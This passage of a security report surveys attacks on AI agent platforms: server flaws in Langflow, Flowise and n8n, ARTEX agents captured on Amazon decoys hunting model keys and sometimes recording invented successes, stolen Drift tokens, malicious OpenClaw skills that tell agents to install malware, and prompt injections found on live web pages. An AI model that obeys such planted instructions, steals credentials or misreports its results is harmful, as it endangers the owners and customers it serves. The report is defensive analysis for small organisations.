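Prompt injection can normally trigger only the actions that the builder gave the agent. A later Flowise flaw, CVE-2026-70477, removes that limit, because injected text ends up running as code on the server. An attacker who plants text in content the agent reads can then do whatever a program on that server can do, such as read the stored keys, even if the builder chose the agent's tools carefully.

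### n8n: the public form as the way in

On January 7, 2026, the security company Cyera published CVE-2026-21858, a flaw in n8n that also scored 10 out of 10. n8n lets builders make web forms that accept files from visitors. The server accepted a visitor's description of the form's contents without checking it, so a visitor could make n8n treat a file already on the server as an upload. In Cyera's demonstration, this exposed the files n8n uses to recognise its administrator. Cyera used them to log in as the administrator and then ran commands on the server.

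The flaw affected n8n versions from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0. The company released 1.121.0, which fixed the flaw, on November 18, 2025, seven weeks before Cyera's report, so users who updated in that time had the fix before the flaw became public.

Many owners had not done so. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, found more than 105,000 vulnerable n8n servers just after the disclosure and slightly under 60,000 days later, on January 11. Some owners of the servers that dropped out of the count may have taken them offline or put them behind a firewall instead of updating them.

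Censys, however, found only about 26,500 exposed n8n hosts of any version. The two organisations search differently and count different things, since one server can be reachable at several addresses. Exposed-server counts are therefore better for tracking a trend within one source than for comparing platforms. Still, both n8n counts are far above the 466 for Langflow in 2025, and a flaw in n8n probably puts many more small organisations at risk than one in Langflow.

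In March 2026, CISA listed a different n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, as exploited. An attacker needs an account to use it. Attacks have also come through n8n's community nodes, which are add-ons written by third parties, but those are supply-chain attacks.

The four main flaws compare as follows:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Made public | First known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Before 1.3.0 | 1.3.0 | April 2025 | By May 2025, when CISA listed it |
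| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 1.8.1 and earlier | 1.9.0 | March 17, 2026 | March 18, 2026, on decoys |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | Before 3.0.6 | 3.0.6 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | 1.65.0 to before 1.121.0 | 1.121.0 | January 7, 2026 | Cyera's demonstration |

### Amazon's decoys and the hunt for model keys

In autumn 2026, Amazon recorded attackers using AI agents to steal from AI platforms. CJ Moses reported this on the company's security blog, in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents*. From October 3 to November 5, Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, captured requests from AI agents. The requests contained the agents' operating memory from campaigns run on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

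The attackers revealed this material to Amazon by accident. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the decoys imitated services that programs use to access language models. A model retains nothing between requests, so an agent has to send its instructions and notes with each one, and the ARTEX agents sent theirs to the decoys.

The notes described a search for model keys. According to Columbus Post, the agents looked for exposed applications, took the keys stored in them, tested them and kept the ones that worked for later use. The targets included Dify, Langflow, FastGPT and RAGFlow, which are tools for building AI applications, and gateways such as LiteLLM. The agents preferred gateways because a single gateway may hold keys for several model companies.

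The agents tried known flaws, including Langflow's from 2025, as well as default administrator passwords, configuration files that anyone could open, and unfinished installations. Software updates don't fix the last three, so the shop owner's relative could run the newest version of Dify and still have every key stolen because he kept the default password.

Amazon called the main campaign "a self-sustaining operation", according to Cybernews, because the attackers used stolen keys to run, at the victims' expense, the models that their agents needed to find more keys. The bills can be large because agents send models a great deal of text. In one intrusion by a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, ARTEX's planning agents used roughly 1.4 billion tokens of input, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

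Such an operation can sustain itself as long as the chance of finding a working key, times what the key is worth before its owner cancels it, exceeds the cost of the search. Two published figures give a rough idea of these amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* cites research by the security company Check Point in which ARTEX agents ran large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that was billed $14,000 for a single day after attackers took its cloud keys and used them to run Claude. If a campaign costs $300, one key like the agency's would pay for about 46 campaigns. A thief who resells keys would get less than their full value, but the gap between these figures is large enough that reselling could still be profitable.

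#### What Amazon could not confirm

The records came from the agents themselves. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that Amazon could not verify the successes the agents recorded on systems outside its own network. This is a serious limitation, because Check Point found that ARTEX agents still fail and sometimes invent successes. The records listed hundreds of targets, and Amazon notified the customers who might be affected. It stressed that attackers had not necessarily broken into every listed system, and the number of actual victims is unknown.

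Press accounts differ on which claim Amazon made with only moderate confidence. IBTimes UK and Columbus Post say it was the use of ARTEX, while Cybernews says it was a link with several groups connected to China. Amazon's opening lines name ARTEX without qualification. The evidence for the link with China includes prompts in simplified Chinese, Chinese time-zone settings and instructions to leave targets in mainland China alone. Someone trying to mislead investigators could imitate all of these, which is a good reason for only moderate confidence.

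According to Moses's text, the decoys captured the requests between October 3 and November 5. Cybernews instead treats those dates as the start of the campaign and the day Amazon disrupted it, and Columbus Post extends the period to mid-November. The campaign may have begun earlier, so an owner who checks old records for signs of theft cannot assume that a server was safe before October 3.

### How common these automated attacks are

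A GitHub user called Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after criminals had used it, but copies kept circulating. In early November, Censys counted 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet, about 650 of them in two blocks of identical machines. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers had found 8,427 such computers by December, nearly all of which had first appeared after the withdrawal.

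These figures count control panels, not attacks. Some panels may belong to professionals testing systems with permission, and because the December figure counts internet addresses, a panel that moved to a new address could appear twice. Both counts miss panels that their owners hid properly. The increase is still large enough to show that withdrawing the original code didn't stop people from installing it.

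McCarthy and Ramati (2026) go further in *Agentic Attacks*, reporting "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents over the three weeks before November 23. They write for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, but they drew on cases the company investigated. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on October 30, also treats intrusions at machine speed as already happening.

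Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports figures from Amazon's decoys, which Amazon presented on December 3. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts on all other technologies rose by 80%. Nearly half of the attack types Amazon first saw this year used flaws published in 2026.

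One automated scanner can make thousands of attempts in an hour, so a ninefold rise in attempts doesn't mean nine times as many attackers or victims. The total also depends on how many AI decoys Amazon was running, which neither Clubic nor the Czech site Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) mentions. Attacks on AI software are still a small share of the nearly two billion hostile interactions of all kinds that the same network records every day.

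#### How much the agents do alone

Automated internet attacks are much older than AI agents. The operator who reached Sysdig's decoys from four addresses could have used a plain script that sent the same text to every server it found. Such a script fails when a server differs from what the script's author expected.

One of Amazon's decoys, which offered a set of tools with no public documentation, recorded a more flexible attacker. It read the tools' descriptions and within 348 milliseconds had correctly used the one that supplied fake cloud keys. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes and tried five methods of getting data out, changing its approach after each failure. Amazon concluded, again with moderate confidence, that the attacker was an autonomous agent, because a person could hardly have worked that fast and a fixed script couldn't have used unfamiliar tools.

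People still direct these campaigns. iTnews reports that a human operator instructed Vapor Panda's agents, and quotes a Google researcher who had seen no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. In Amazon's key-hunting campaign, operators set the order in which the agents worked through countries and told them to put companies' live systems ahead of personal projects. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, but CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside only nine.

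The FBI's November 13 alert emphasizes more how little skill attackers now need. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once, and some intrusions went from target selection to privileged access in less than three hours.

### What this means for a small organisation that updates late

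The shop owner's relative looks after the server in his spare time and installs updates on the first of each month. After Langflow disclosed its second flaw on March 17, the shop's server would have stayed vulnerable for at least 15 days, until April 1. Attackers targeted Sysdig's decoys within one day of the disclosure. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports a similar interval for LiteLLM, where attackers first tried to exploit a flaw within days of its becoming public on April 10.

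A monthly update routine would have fixed Flowise's flaw in time, and n8n's before most people had heard of it. But the relative can't tell in advance how soon attackers will exploit the next flaw. It could take them 20 hours or six months, so he has to prepare for 20 hours.

The owner also can't count on strangers overlooking a new server. In Amazon's study, the median time before a new decoy received its first visit fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Clubic calls these visits attacks, but Computertrends calls them first contacts, which could include harmless scans. Either way, if an owner waits a few hours to set a password, strangers may already have visited the server.

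Small businesses have always had something worth stealing, though they have often assumed otherwise. An attacker who had to examine each server by hand had reason to skip the shop and look for a bank, but an agent can search the shop's server and sort what it finds for very little money. Even if the shop's customer list is worth nothing to the thief, its model key works as well as a bank's until someone cancels it or it reaches a spending limit. The instruction to favour companies over personal projects gives hobbyists some protection, but it doesn't protect a shop with a live order system, because the shop is a company.

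ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, watched what happened to cloud keys planted on a decoy. The thief's software tried them on Amazon's model service within seconds, using one of the cheapest models available. The blog suggests that the thief may have been checking the keys before selling them, looking for free use of a model, or finding out what else the keys could open. In all three cases the owner has almost no time to react between the theft and the first use.

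Cloud billing runs about a day behind use, according to Wiggers, so the bill may arrive too late to serve as a warning. The three-person agency lost its $14,000 in one day. For a business of that size, such a bill could cost more than losing its data. The shop might face both losses, because the same server holds the token for its order database.

Attackers also keep returning to old flaws. ETN's *Tekoäly varasti 50 000 digitaalista avainta*, a Finnish report, describes a campaign that the security company CloudSEK uncovered. Between November 9 and 19, 2026, attackers took more than 50,000 keys and other credentials from over 19,000 servers. Nearly 3,000 of the credentials were for AI services. The victims included small firms in dozens of countries. The attackers got in through React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software. The flaw had been public since December 2025, so the victims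 had left it open for eleven months. Moses's blog records that the first groups tried React2Shell within hours of its disclosure.

The React2Shell campaign shows that a late update doesn't cancel keys that attackers have already copied, though React2Shell itself isn't a flaw in the design of an agent builder. CloudSEK therefore advises owners to replace any keys that may have leaked and to check the server for intruders. If the relative updates Langflow on April 1 without replacing the keys, a thief who copied them on March 20 can still read the shop's orders. To replace them all, the relative would need a list of every service the server connects to, and someone who built the agent by clicking through menus may never have made one.

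Owners who can't update within a day can reduce the risk by letting only their own staff reach the editor. That would probably have kept strangers away from the flaw in Flowise's settings, but it would not have been enough for n8n, where the flaw was in the public form that customers needed to open.

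## Salesloft Drift and OpenClaw: compromised suppliers and malicious add-ons

The shop's owner could move to a hosted platform or install every update within hours and still lose customer data through something she neither built nor runs. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens that the software supplier Salesloft held for its customers. In early 2026, criminals published hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Both were real attacks, as were two smaller cases involving add-ons for n8n and the email service Postmark.

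### Salesloft Drift: a supplier loses its customers' tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. According to The Record, a security news site, Salesloft bought Drift in 2024, and customers typically connect it to other systems to track their dealings with visitors. Those systems often include Salesforce.

The thieves started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. They downloaded material from it and added a guest user. CyberScoop quotes Salesloft's statement that they then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and obtained the tokens for its customers' connections. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the case, give most of the later dates:

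| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The thieves use Salesloft's GitHub account and explore its systems |
| August 8 to at least August 18 | They export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| August 9 | They read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| August 26 | Google publishes its report |
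| August 28 | Google extends its warning to everything connected to Drift |
| September 7 | Salesforce restores its connection with Salesloft |

#### Why passwords and second factors did not help

Suppose the shop had connected Drift to Salesforce. The owner would have logged in to Salesforce once, with her password and a code from her phone, and clicked to allow the connection. Salesforce would then have issued Drift an access token and a refresh token. A program can exchange the refresh token for a new access token when the old one expires.

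Salesforce checks the password and the second-factor code when someone logs in, but a program with a valid token from an earlier login doesn't have to log in again. The thieves took both kinds of token, so they could use the owner's access without logging in, and a longer password or a better second factor would not have stopped them.

The thieves didn't have to deceive a language model either. They sent their queries straight to Salesforce without going through Drift's chat agent, so a filter for hostile prompts would have had nothing to examine. They counted the records of each type and then exported them. A stolen token is a much faster way to copy a database than deceiving an agent. One query in Google's report requests up to 10,000 support cases, whereas Zenity's emails to its copy of McKinsey's agent could extract about 100 rows at a time.

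#### What the thieves took, and from how many organisations

The thieves exported data on customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Larsen and colleagues think the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People often paste these credentials into support requests. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of the affected companies checked the data that might have leaked, and warned their own customers when they found those customers' secrets in the tickets. The theft therefore also put those customers at risk, though they may never have heard of Drift.

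Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The number of organisations that lost data is probably between the two, because Google's figure may include some that lost nothing, and some companies that lost data may not have announced it.

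A company could also be affected without being told. The software company Elastic received no notice, but investigated because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but one email account had been exposed through Drift's email connection. Google's first report had included Salesloft's assurance that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days later, Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift as compromised.

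Salesloft said the theft did not result from a weakness in Drift (SecurityWeek). This may be true of the chat software, but the thieves took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into its GitHub account. Customers therefore had little basis for judging whether another supplier had the same weakness.

### OpenClaw: malicious skills on a public marketplace

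OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that such agents run with all the rights of the person who starts them. They can use that person's files, browser, messaging apps and stored passwords. Some users are small businesses. The OpenClaw blog features a man from a family pest-control firm in Ocala, Florida, who helps other local companies learn to run the agent themselves.

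Users extend OpenClaw with skills, most of which they get from a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is mainly a file of written instructions that tells the agent how to do a job, though it may come with scripts. Xiong and Zhang found in *After the Party* (2026) that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an early attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

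#### How researchers counted the malicious skills

Koi (2026), a company that sells protection against malicious add-ons, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and published its results on February 1. It judged 341 of them (12%) malicious and attributed 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but their share had fallen to about 8% because the marketplace had grown even faster, to more than 10,700 skills.

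Other counts from the same period are hard to reconcile with Koi's. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts by February 5, with 677 coming from a single account. *Technical Report* (2026), another study of ClawHub, confirmed only 76 malicious skills by hand, but its researchers didn't have time to check every skill their scanner flagged. They also counted a copy under a new name or author as a separate skill, and noticed that attackers often republished the same skill. Counts like these partly measure how many copies a few people uploaded, so those 1,184 skills may represent only a handful of distinct attacks.

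Some published figures measure security flaws in skills rather than malicious intent. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills. A careless author can introduce such flaws as easily as a criminal can.

The number of victims is unknown. Download counts would be a poor estimate because the attackers inflated them, along with ratings, to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

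#### What the skills did and how they persuaded people

Most of the ClawHavoc skills used the same trick. Each offered something useful, such as summaries of YouTube videos, and had professional-looking documentation. A prerequisites section claimed that the skill wouldn't work until the user installed another program. Windows users received a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan. Mac users were told to copy a command from a web page and run it.

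The Windows program recorded what the user typed. The Mac program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. About a third of the campaign's skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, but 17 were advertised as connecting OpenClaw to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services, a feature a small business might well want.

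Koi also found 29 skills that imitated the name of ClawHub's own software, so a user who mistyped the name could land on one of them. Attackers disguised other skills as automatic updaters and, by mid-February, as security scanners.

A few skills had no suspicious prerequisite. Two that searched a betting market worked as described, but a hidden line of code let the attacker run commands on the user's computer whenever someone searched. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent OpenClaw's configuration file, including any keys stored in it, to an outside address.

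Koi describes people who follow the false installation steps themselves, while some skills described by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tell the agent to carry them out. An agent with permission to run commands may then infect the computer without the user copying anything. This works much like prompt injection, except that the user chose to install the malicious text. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) points out that such instructions can be written entirely in ordinary language, so a scanner has no program code to recognise.

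#### The checks that ClawHub added

In February 2026, OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. VirusTotal also uses a language model to summarise what a skill does. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans every day. OpenClaw warned at the time that a clean result doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

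Between February and May, Unit 42 identified five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub had given one of them a "Pass". A third contained 22 megabytes of padding to get past scanners, many of which skip very large files. Another security company had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The other two skills stole no passwords. One had its users' agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet, for a scheme that benefited the operator. The other gave financial advice and used links that earned its publisher a commission. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched the current list of products from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill's files, and a daily scan of those files would not detect the change.

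OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. These five examples show that the checks could fail, but not how often they did. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells Koi's product, so it doesn't provide an independent check on Koi's findings.

ClawHub extended its checks in June. OpenClaw announced that a skill now passes through VirusTotal, ClawHub's own code analysis and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. ClawScan, an AI reviewer, uses all three results to rate the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Each skill comes with a card that lists its publisher, abilities and ClawScan's findings. OpenClaw later added a scanner from Tencent.

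When OpenClaw ran the June system on 67,453 published skills, ClawScan rated 206 of them malicious, or 0.3%. This figure isn't comparable with Koi's 12%, because ClawHub had already removed many of the skills that Koi reported, and Koi's researchers checked their findings themselves, whereas ClawScan is automatic. Any malicious skill that ClawScan misses is counted as clean or suspicious. ClawScan rated 25,504 skills (38%) suspicious, too many for a user to take each warning seriously.

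The scanners also rarely agreed. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, although SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all the skills on ClawHub. OpenClaw says each scanner looks for different risks, which is plausible. But ClawScan sees the scanners' results before it decides, so its verdicts aren't independent evidence of which scanner is right.

Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers thought 69 deserved a closer look. After the researchers weighted the sample, individual scanners caught between 22% and 61% of such skills. A skill could deserve a closer look because of a privacy or financial concern, so these figures don't measure how well the scanners detect malware. The sample came from just 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could match, so it may not represent the whole marketplace.

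Someone choosing a skill usually has no feedback from earlier users to go by. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment.

These checks apply only to add-ons that come through ClawHub. ClawHub's installer won't install a malicious release that ClawHub has quarantined, but people can still get add-ons from GitHub or from a file someone sends them. OpenClaw's developers don't intend to prevent this, because they believe users should control their own machines.

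### Add-ons for n8n and Postmark

Malicious add-ons have also affected businesses that don't use OpenClaw. n8n users can install third-party community nodes to connect its agents and automations to more services. In January 2026, the security company Endor Labs reported that attackers had published eight malicious packages posing as these nodes. One imitated a Google Ads connection, showing users an ordinary form for linking an advertising account and then sending the resulting token to the attackers.

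The attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw in n8n itself. A community node runs with the same access as n8n, and n8n has to decrypt a token before the node can use it. Encrypting the stored tokens therefore doesn't protect them from a malicious node.

The second case involved a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets outside developers add such tools to any compatible agent. One hostile tool server can therefore reach users of many platforms.

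Businesses use Postmark to send email such as receipts and password resets. A developer with no connection to the company published a tool server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as expected. In September 2025, Koi found that version 1.0.16 also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

If the shop's support agent had used postmark-mcp, the add-on's developer would have received a copy of each reply, including the customer's address and order details. The customers would still have received their emails, so neither they nor the owner would have noticed anything. The agent would have followed its instructions correctly, since the add-on made the copy after the agent handed over the message.

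### What a buyer could have seen beforehand

A supplier that thieves break into and an add-on that its author made hostile can cause similar harm, but a buyer has different chances of avoiding them:

| Case | When it became dangerous | What a buyer could see | What a buyer could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | When thieves broke into the supplier | Which records and mailboxes Drift could read | The break-in, until August 2025 |
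| ClawHavoc skills | From the start | A demand to install an unknown program | What that program did |
| Malicious n8n nodes | From the start | An unknown publisher | Where the node sent the token |
| postmark-mcp | In version 1.0.16 | A publisher unconnected with Postmark | The change still to come |

A careful buyer would probably have approved Drift, because an established company sold it and Salesforce listed it in its own app store until the theft. Thieves later reached other Salesforce customers' data through Gainsight, also a trusted supplier. Buyers can learn something about a supplier's intentions from its reputation, but much less about how well it guards its tokens.

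The buyer could still have asked what Drift would be able to read. A chat agent that records new enquiries may not need access to old support cases, and thieves can't use a stolen token to export records the token doesn't cover. A company that had stopped using Drift but left it connected took the same risk for no benefit.

The ClawHavoc skills had more visible warning signs. Koi's list includes dozens of skills with the same name followed by a few random letters, such as 29 versions of one YouTube tool. Someone searching for this tool might have wondered why there were so many versions. One of the n8n packages also had a name that was mostly random letters. But a list of prerequisites wouldn't necessarily have seemed odd to non-specialists, who often have to install one program before another will work.

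The betting tools with the hidden line were much harder to recognise as malicious. They worked as advertised, and the line was buried deep in their code. Someone who builds agents from menus could not realistically have found it.

A buyer who checked the code of an early version of postmark-mcp before installing it would have found nothing wrong and gained false confidence. Like Drift, the add-on became dangerous only after customers had come to rely on it. A buyer could have noticed that Postmark wasn't the publisher, but many useful add-ons come from independent developers, so that alone would hardly have looked like proof of fraud.

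The attacks also differ in how easily companies can stop them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on a single day, which cut off the thieves' access to every customer's Salesforce data, though the companies couldn't recover the data already stolen. ClawHub can delete a skill from the marketplace, but it can't remove a program that the skill has installed on someone's computer. Unit 42 found that some early skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker's server even after the user had removed the skill.

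## Which attacks are most pressing now: the cases compared

The shop's owner can't prepare for all these attacks at once, so she needs to know which ones criminals use and which ones only researchers have carried out.

| Case | Way in | What the attacker needed | Did a person have to act? | What the attacker could take or change | Who could fix it | Demonstration or real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
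| Copy of McKinsey's agent | Email | An email account | No | Customer records | Microsoft; the builder, by fixing the recipient | Demonstration |
| Tenable's travel agent | Customer chat | Access to the chat | No | Card details, prices | The builder | Demonstration |
| ShareLeak | Public form | Access to the form | No | Customers' contact details | Microsoft | Demonstration |
| ForcedLeak, PipeLeak, SalesBleed | Public lead form | Access to the form and, in two cases, a domain | Yes, an employee asked about the lead | Customer records | Salesforce | Demonstration |
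| BodySnatcher | Chatbot connection | A shared secret and an administrator's email address | No | A company's whole ServiceNow system | ServiceNow | Demonstration |
| ServiceNow agent teams | Support ticket | An account that can create tickets | Yes, an administrator used an agent | Confidential tickets | The customer, by changing defaults | Demonstration |
| AgentForger | ChatGPT link | A link and a mailbox | Yes, an employee clicked | Email, files, messages in the employee's name | OpenAI | Demonstration |
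| Dialogflow CX | Shared code environment | The right to edit one agent | No | Other agents' conversations | Google | Demonstration |
| n8n form flaw | Public upload form | A flaw in the server | No | The server and its keys | n8n, then the server's owner | Demonstration |
| Langflow and Flowise flaws | Exposed server | A known flaw | No | The server and its keys | The developers, then the server's owner | Real attacks, partly on decoys |
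| Hunt for model keys | Exposed server | A known flaw or a default password | No | Model keys | The server's owner | Real attack |
| Salesloft Drift | Supplier | Access to the supplier's cloud | No | Salesforce records, some email | Salesloft and Salesforce | Real attack |
| OpenClaw skills | Add-on marketplace | An account | Yes, a user installed the skill | Passwords, cryptocurrency | ClawHub, in part | Real attack |
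| n8n nodes and postmark-mcp | Add-on | A published package | Yes, a user installed it | Tokens, copies of email | The user, by removing it | Real attack |

Eight of the nine demonstrations took place on hosted platforms. The real attacks all came through exposed servers, a supplier or add-ons, and the attackers rarely had to mislead a language model. They did that only with some of the OpenClaw skills, which contained instructions for the agent to install a harmful program.

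### A ranking by four criteria

The ranking below uses four criteria. Observed use is whether criminals have carried out the attack and whether anyone has confirmed a victim. Ease is how little skill, money or prior access an attacker needs. Reach is how many organisations one flaw or theft can affect, and damage is the worst an attacker could do. Observed use counts most because researchers choose their own targets, which can make an attack look easier or more harmful than it would be elsewhere.

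| Rank | Threat | Observed use | Ease | Reach | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theft of keys and tokens | Confirmed victims | Hard at a well-run supplier, easy on a neglected server | Hundreds of companies through one supplier | Everything the token covers, plus model bills |
| 2 | Attacks on exposed servers | Recorded attacks, few named victims | Easy once a flaw is public | Every server without the update | The server and every key on it |
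| 3 | Malicious add-ons | Hundreds published, victims unknown | Easy to publish, but someone must install them | Everyone who installs one | Passwords, tokens, email |
| 4 | Prompt injection through forms, email and chat | Many demonstrations, no confirmed loss on these platforms | Easy to try, uncertain to work | Any agent that reads strangers' text | Whatever the agent may do |
| 5 | Flaws in a platform's logins and permissions | Demonstrations only | Hard to find, then easy to use | Many customers until the vendor's fix | Up to full control |

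The top two threats overlap because attackers often break into a server to get its keys. They should still be ranked separately, because an organisation can update its own server but has no control over Salesloft's.

The evidence for these cases also varies in strength. In the Drift case, 22 companies confirmed that the theft affected them. For Langflow and Flowise, the evidence is mostly official listings that name no victims and attempted attacks on decoys, so the harm to real owners is partly an inference.

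Some newer cases support that inference. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a hacker whose working folder reached OALABS, a malware research group. He gave AI coding tools a list of addresses and a vague instruction to investigate them. The tools found services open to the internet, looked up their known flaws and wrote the attack code. He broke into at least 14 companies this way with almost no skill, though he apparently made no money. The same method would work on an unpatched Langflow server.

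In India, attackers did get money. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a November warning from CERT-In, the government's cyber security agency. Attackers changed business records or approval relationships, then let the normal payment process send the money. CERT-In gave no total, but another Indian agency described unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees and blamed unpatched or badly configured servers. The attackers used AI agents as tools and didn't hijack anyone else's, but an agent that pays invoices from a database would be exposed to the same attack because it would pay whichever account the altered record named.

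Keys can also leak from AI services. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos put decoy cloud keys and web addresses into about two million prompts between July and November, and that outsiders used some of the keys. The newsletter doesn't give the number of keys used, so the test shows that such theft happens but not how often. The risk is still a good reason never to paste a key into an agent's instructions.

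Prompt injection ranks fourth because few victims are known. If observed use didn't count, it might well rank first, because a stranger can try it with just an email and it threatens every agent that reads outside text. Fourth place may therefore be too low if many victims have gone unnoticed.

### Injected instructions on live web pages and in email

Several groups looked for real injections in 2026 instead of staging their own. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and Google both searched archives of the public web. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* draws on data a security company collects from web traffic. Microsoft looked at email twice, reporting in February on links that open an AI assistant with an instruction already filled in (Microsoft, 2026) and in September on instructions written in invisible characters (Microsoft, 2026).

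| Study | Sample | Injections found | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus 3,346 results from two scanning services | 15,387, on 11,722 pages | About 10% tried to manipulate a reputation |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | No total published | A "small number" aimed at stealing data |
| Unit 42 | Its own web data, size not published | No total published; 12 cases described | 14.2% aimed at destroying data, 9.5% at passing content checks |
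| Microsoft, links | 60 days of AI-related links in email | 50 prompts from 31 companies | All promotional, none from criminals |
| Microsoft, invisible characters | A sample from millions of flagged emails | None | None contained an injection; the emails were ordinary phishing |

Injections on the web are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight of every million pages in the main web archive. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. Nearly half of all the injections were meant to protect a site's content or to identify AI visitors. In tests, models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time.

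Google found a similar mixture of pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI agents away. Its example of attempted data theft came from a website author running an experiment. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a total, we can't tell whether that means a few dozen more pages or several thousand. The headline of Search Engine World's April article on the study, *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*, overstates the findings. Google concluded that attackers were experimenting, though it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more useful targets.

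Unit 42 goes further and calls the technique "actively weaponized". Its best evidence is a scam page selling military glasses, which contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Four of its 12 other cases tried to make an agent spend money, including one that requested $5,000. These are clearly attempts at fraud or something close to it, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. It also rated severity by what the attacker intended rather than what happened, so a hidden comment telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent obeyed it. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples from live sites, some aimed at fraud or the theft of keys.

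The two email studies are closer to the shop's situation. The links in the first worked much like AgentForger's, but Microsoft found that real businesses were behind all of them and wanted the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. In the second, the number of flagged emails jumped from about 21,000 on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day. The emails Microsoft inspected contained no instructions to an AI. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to get ordinary loan scams past spam filters.

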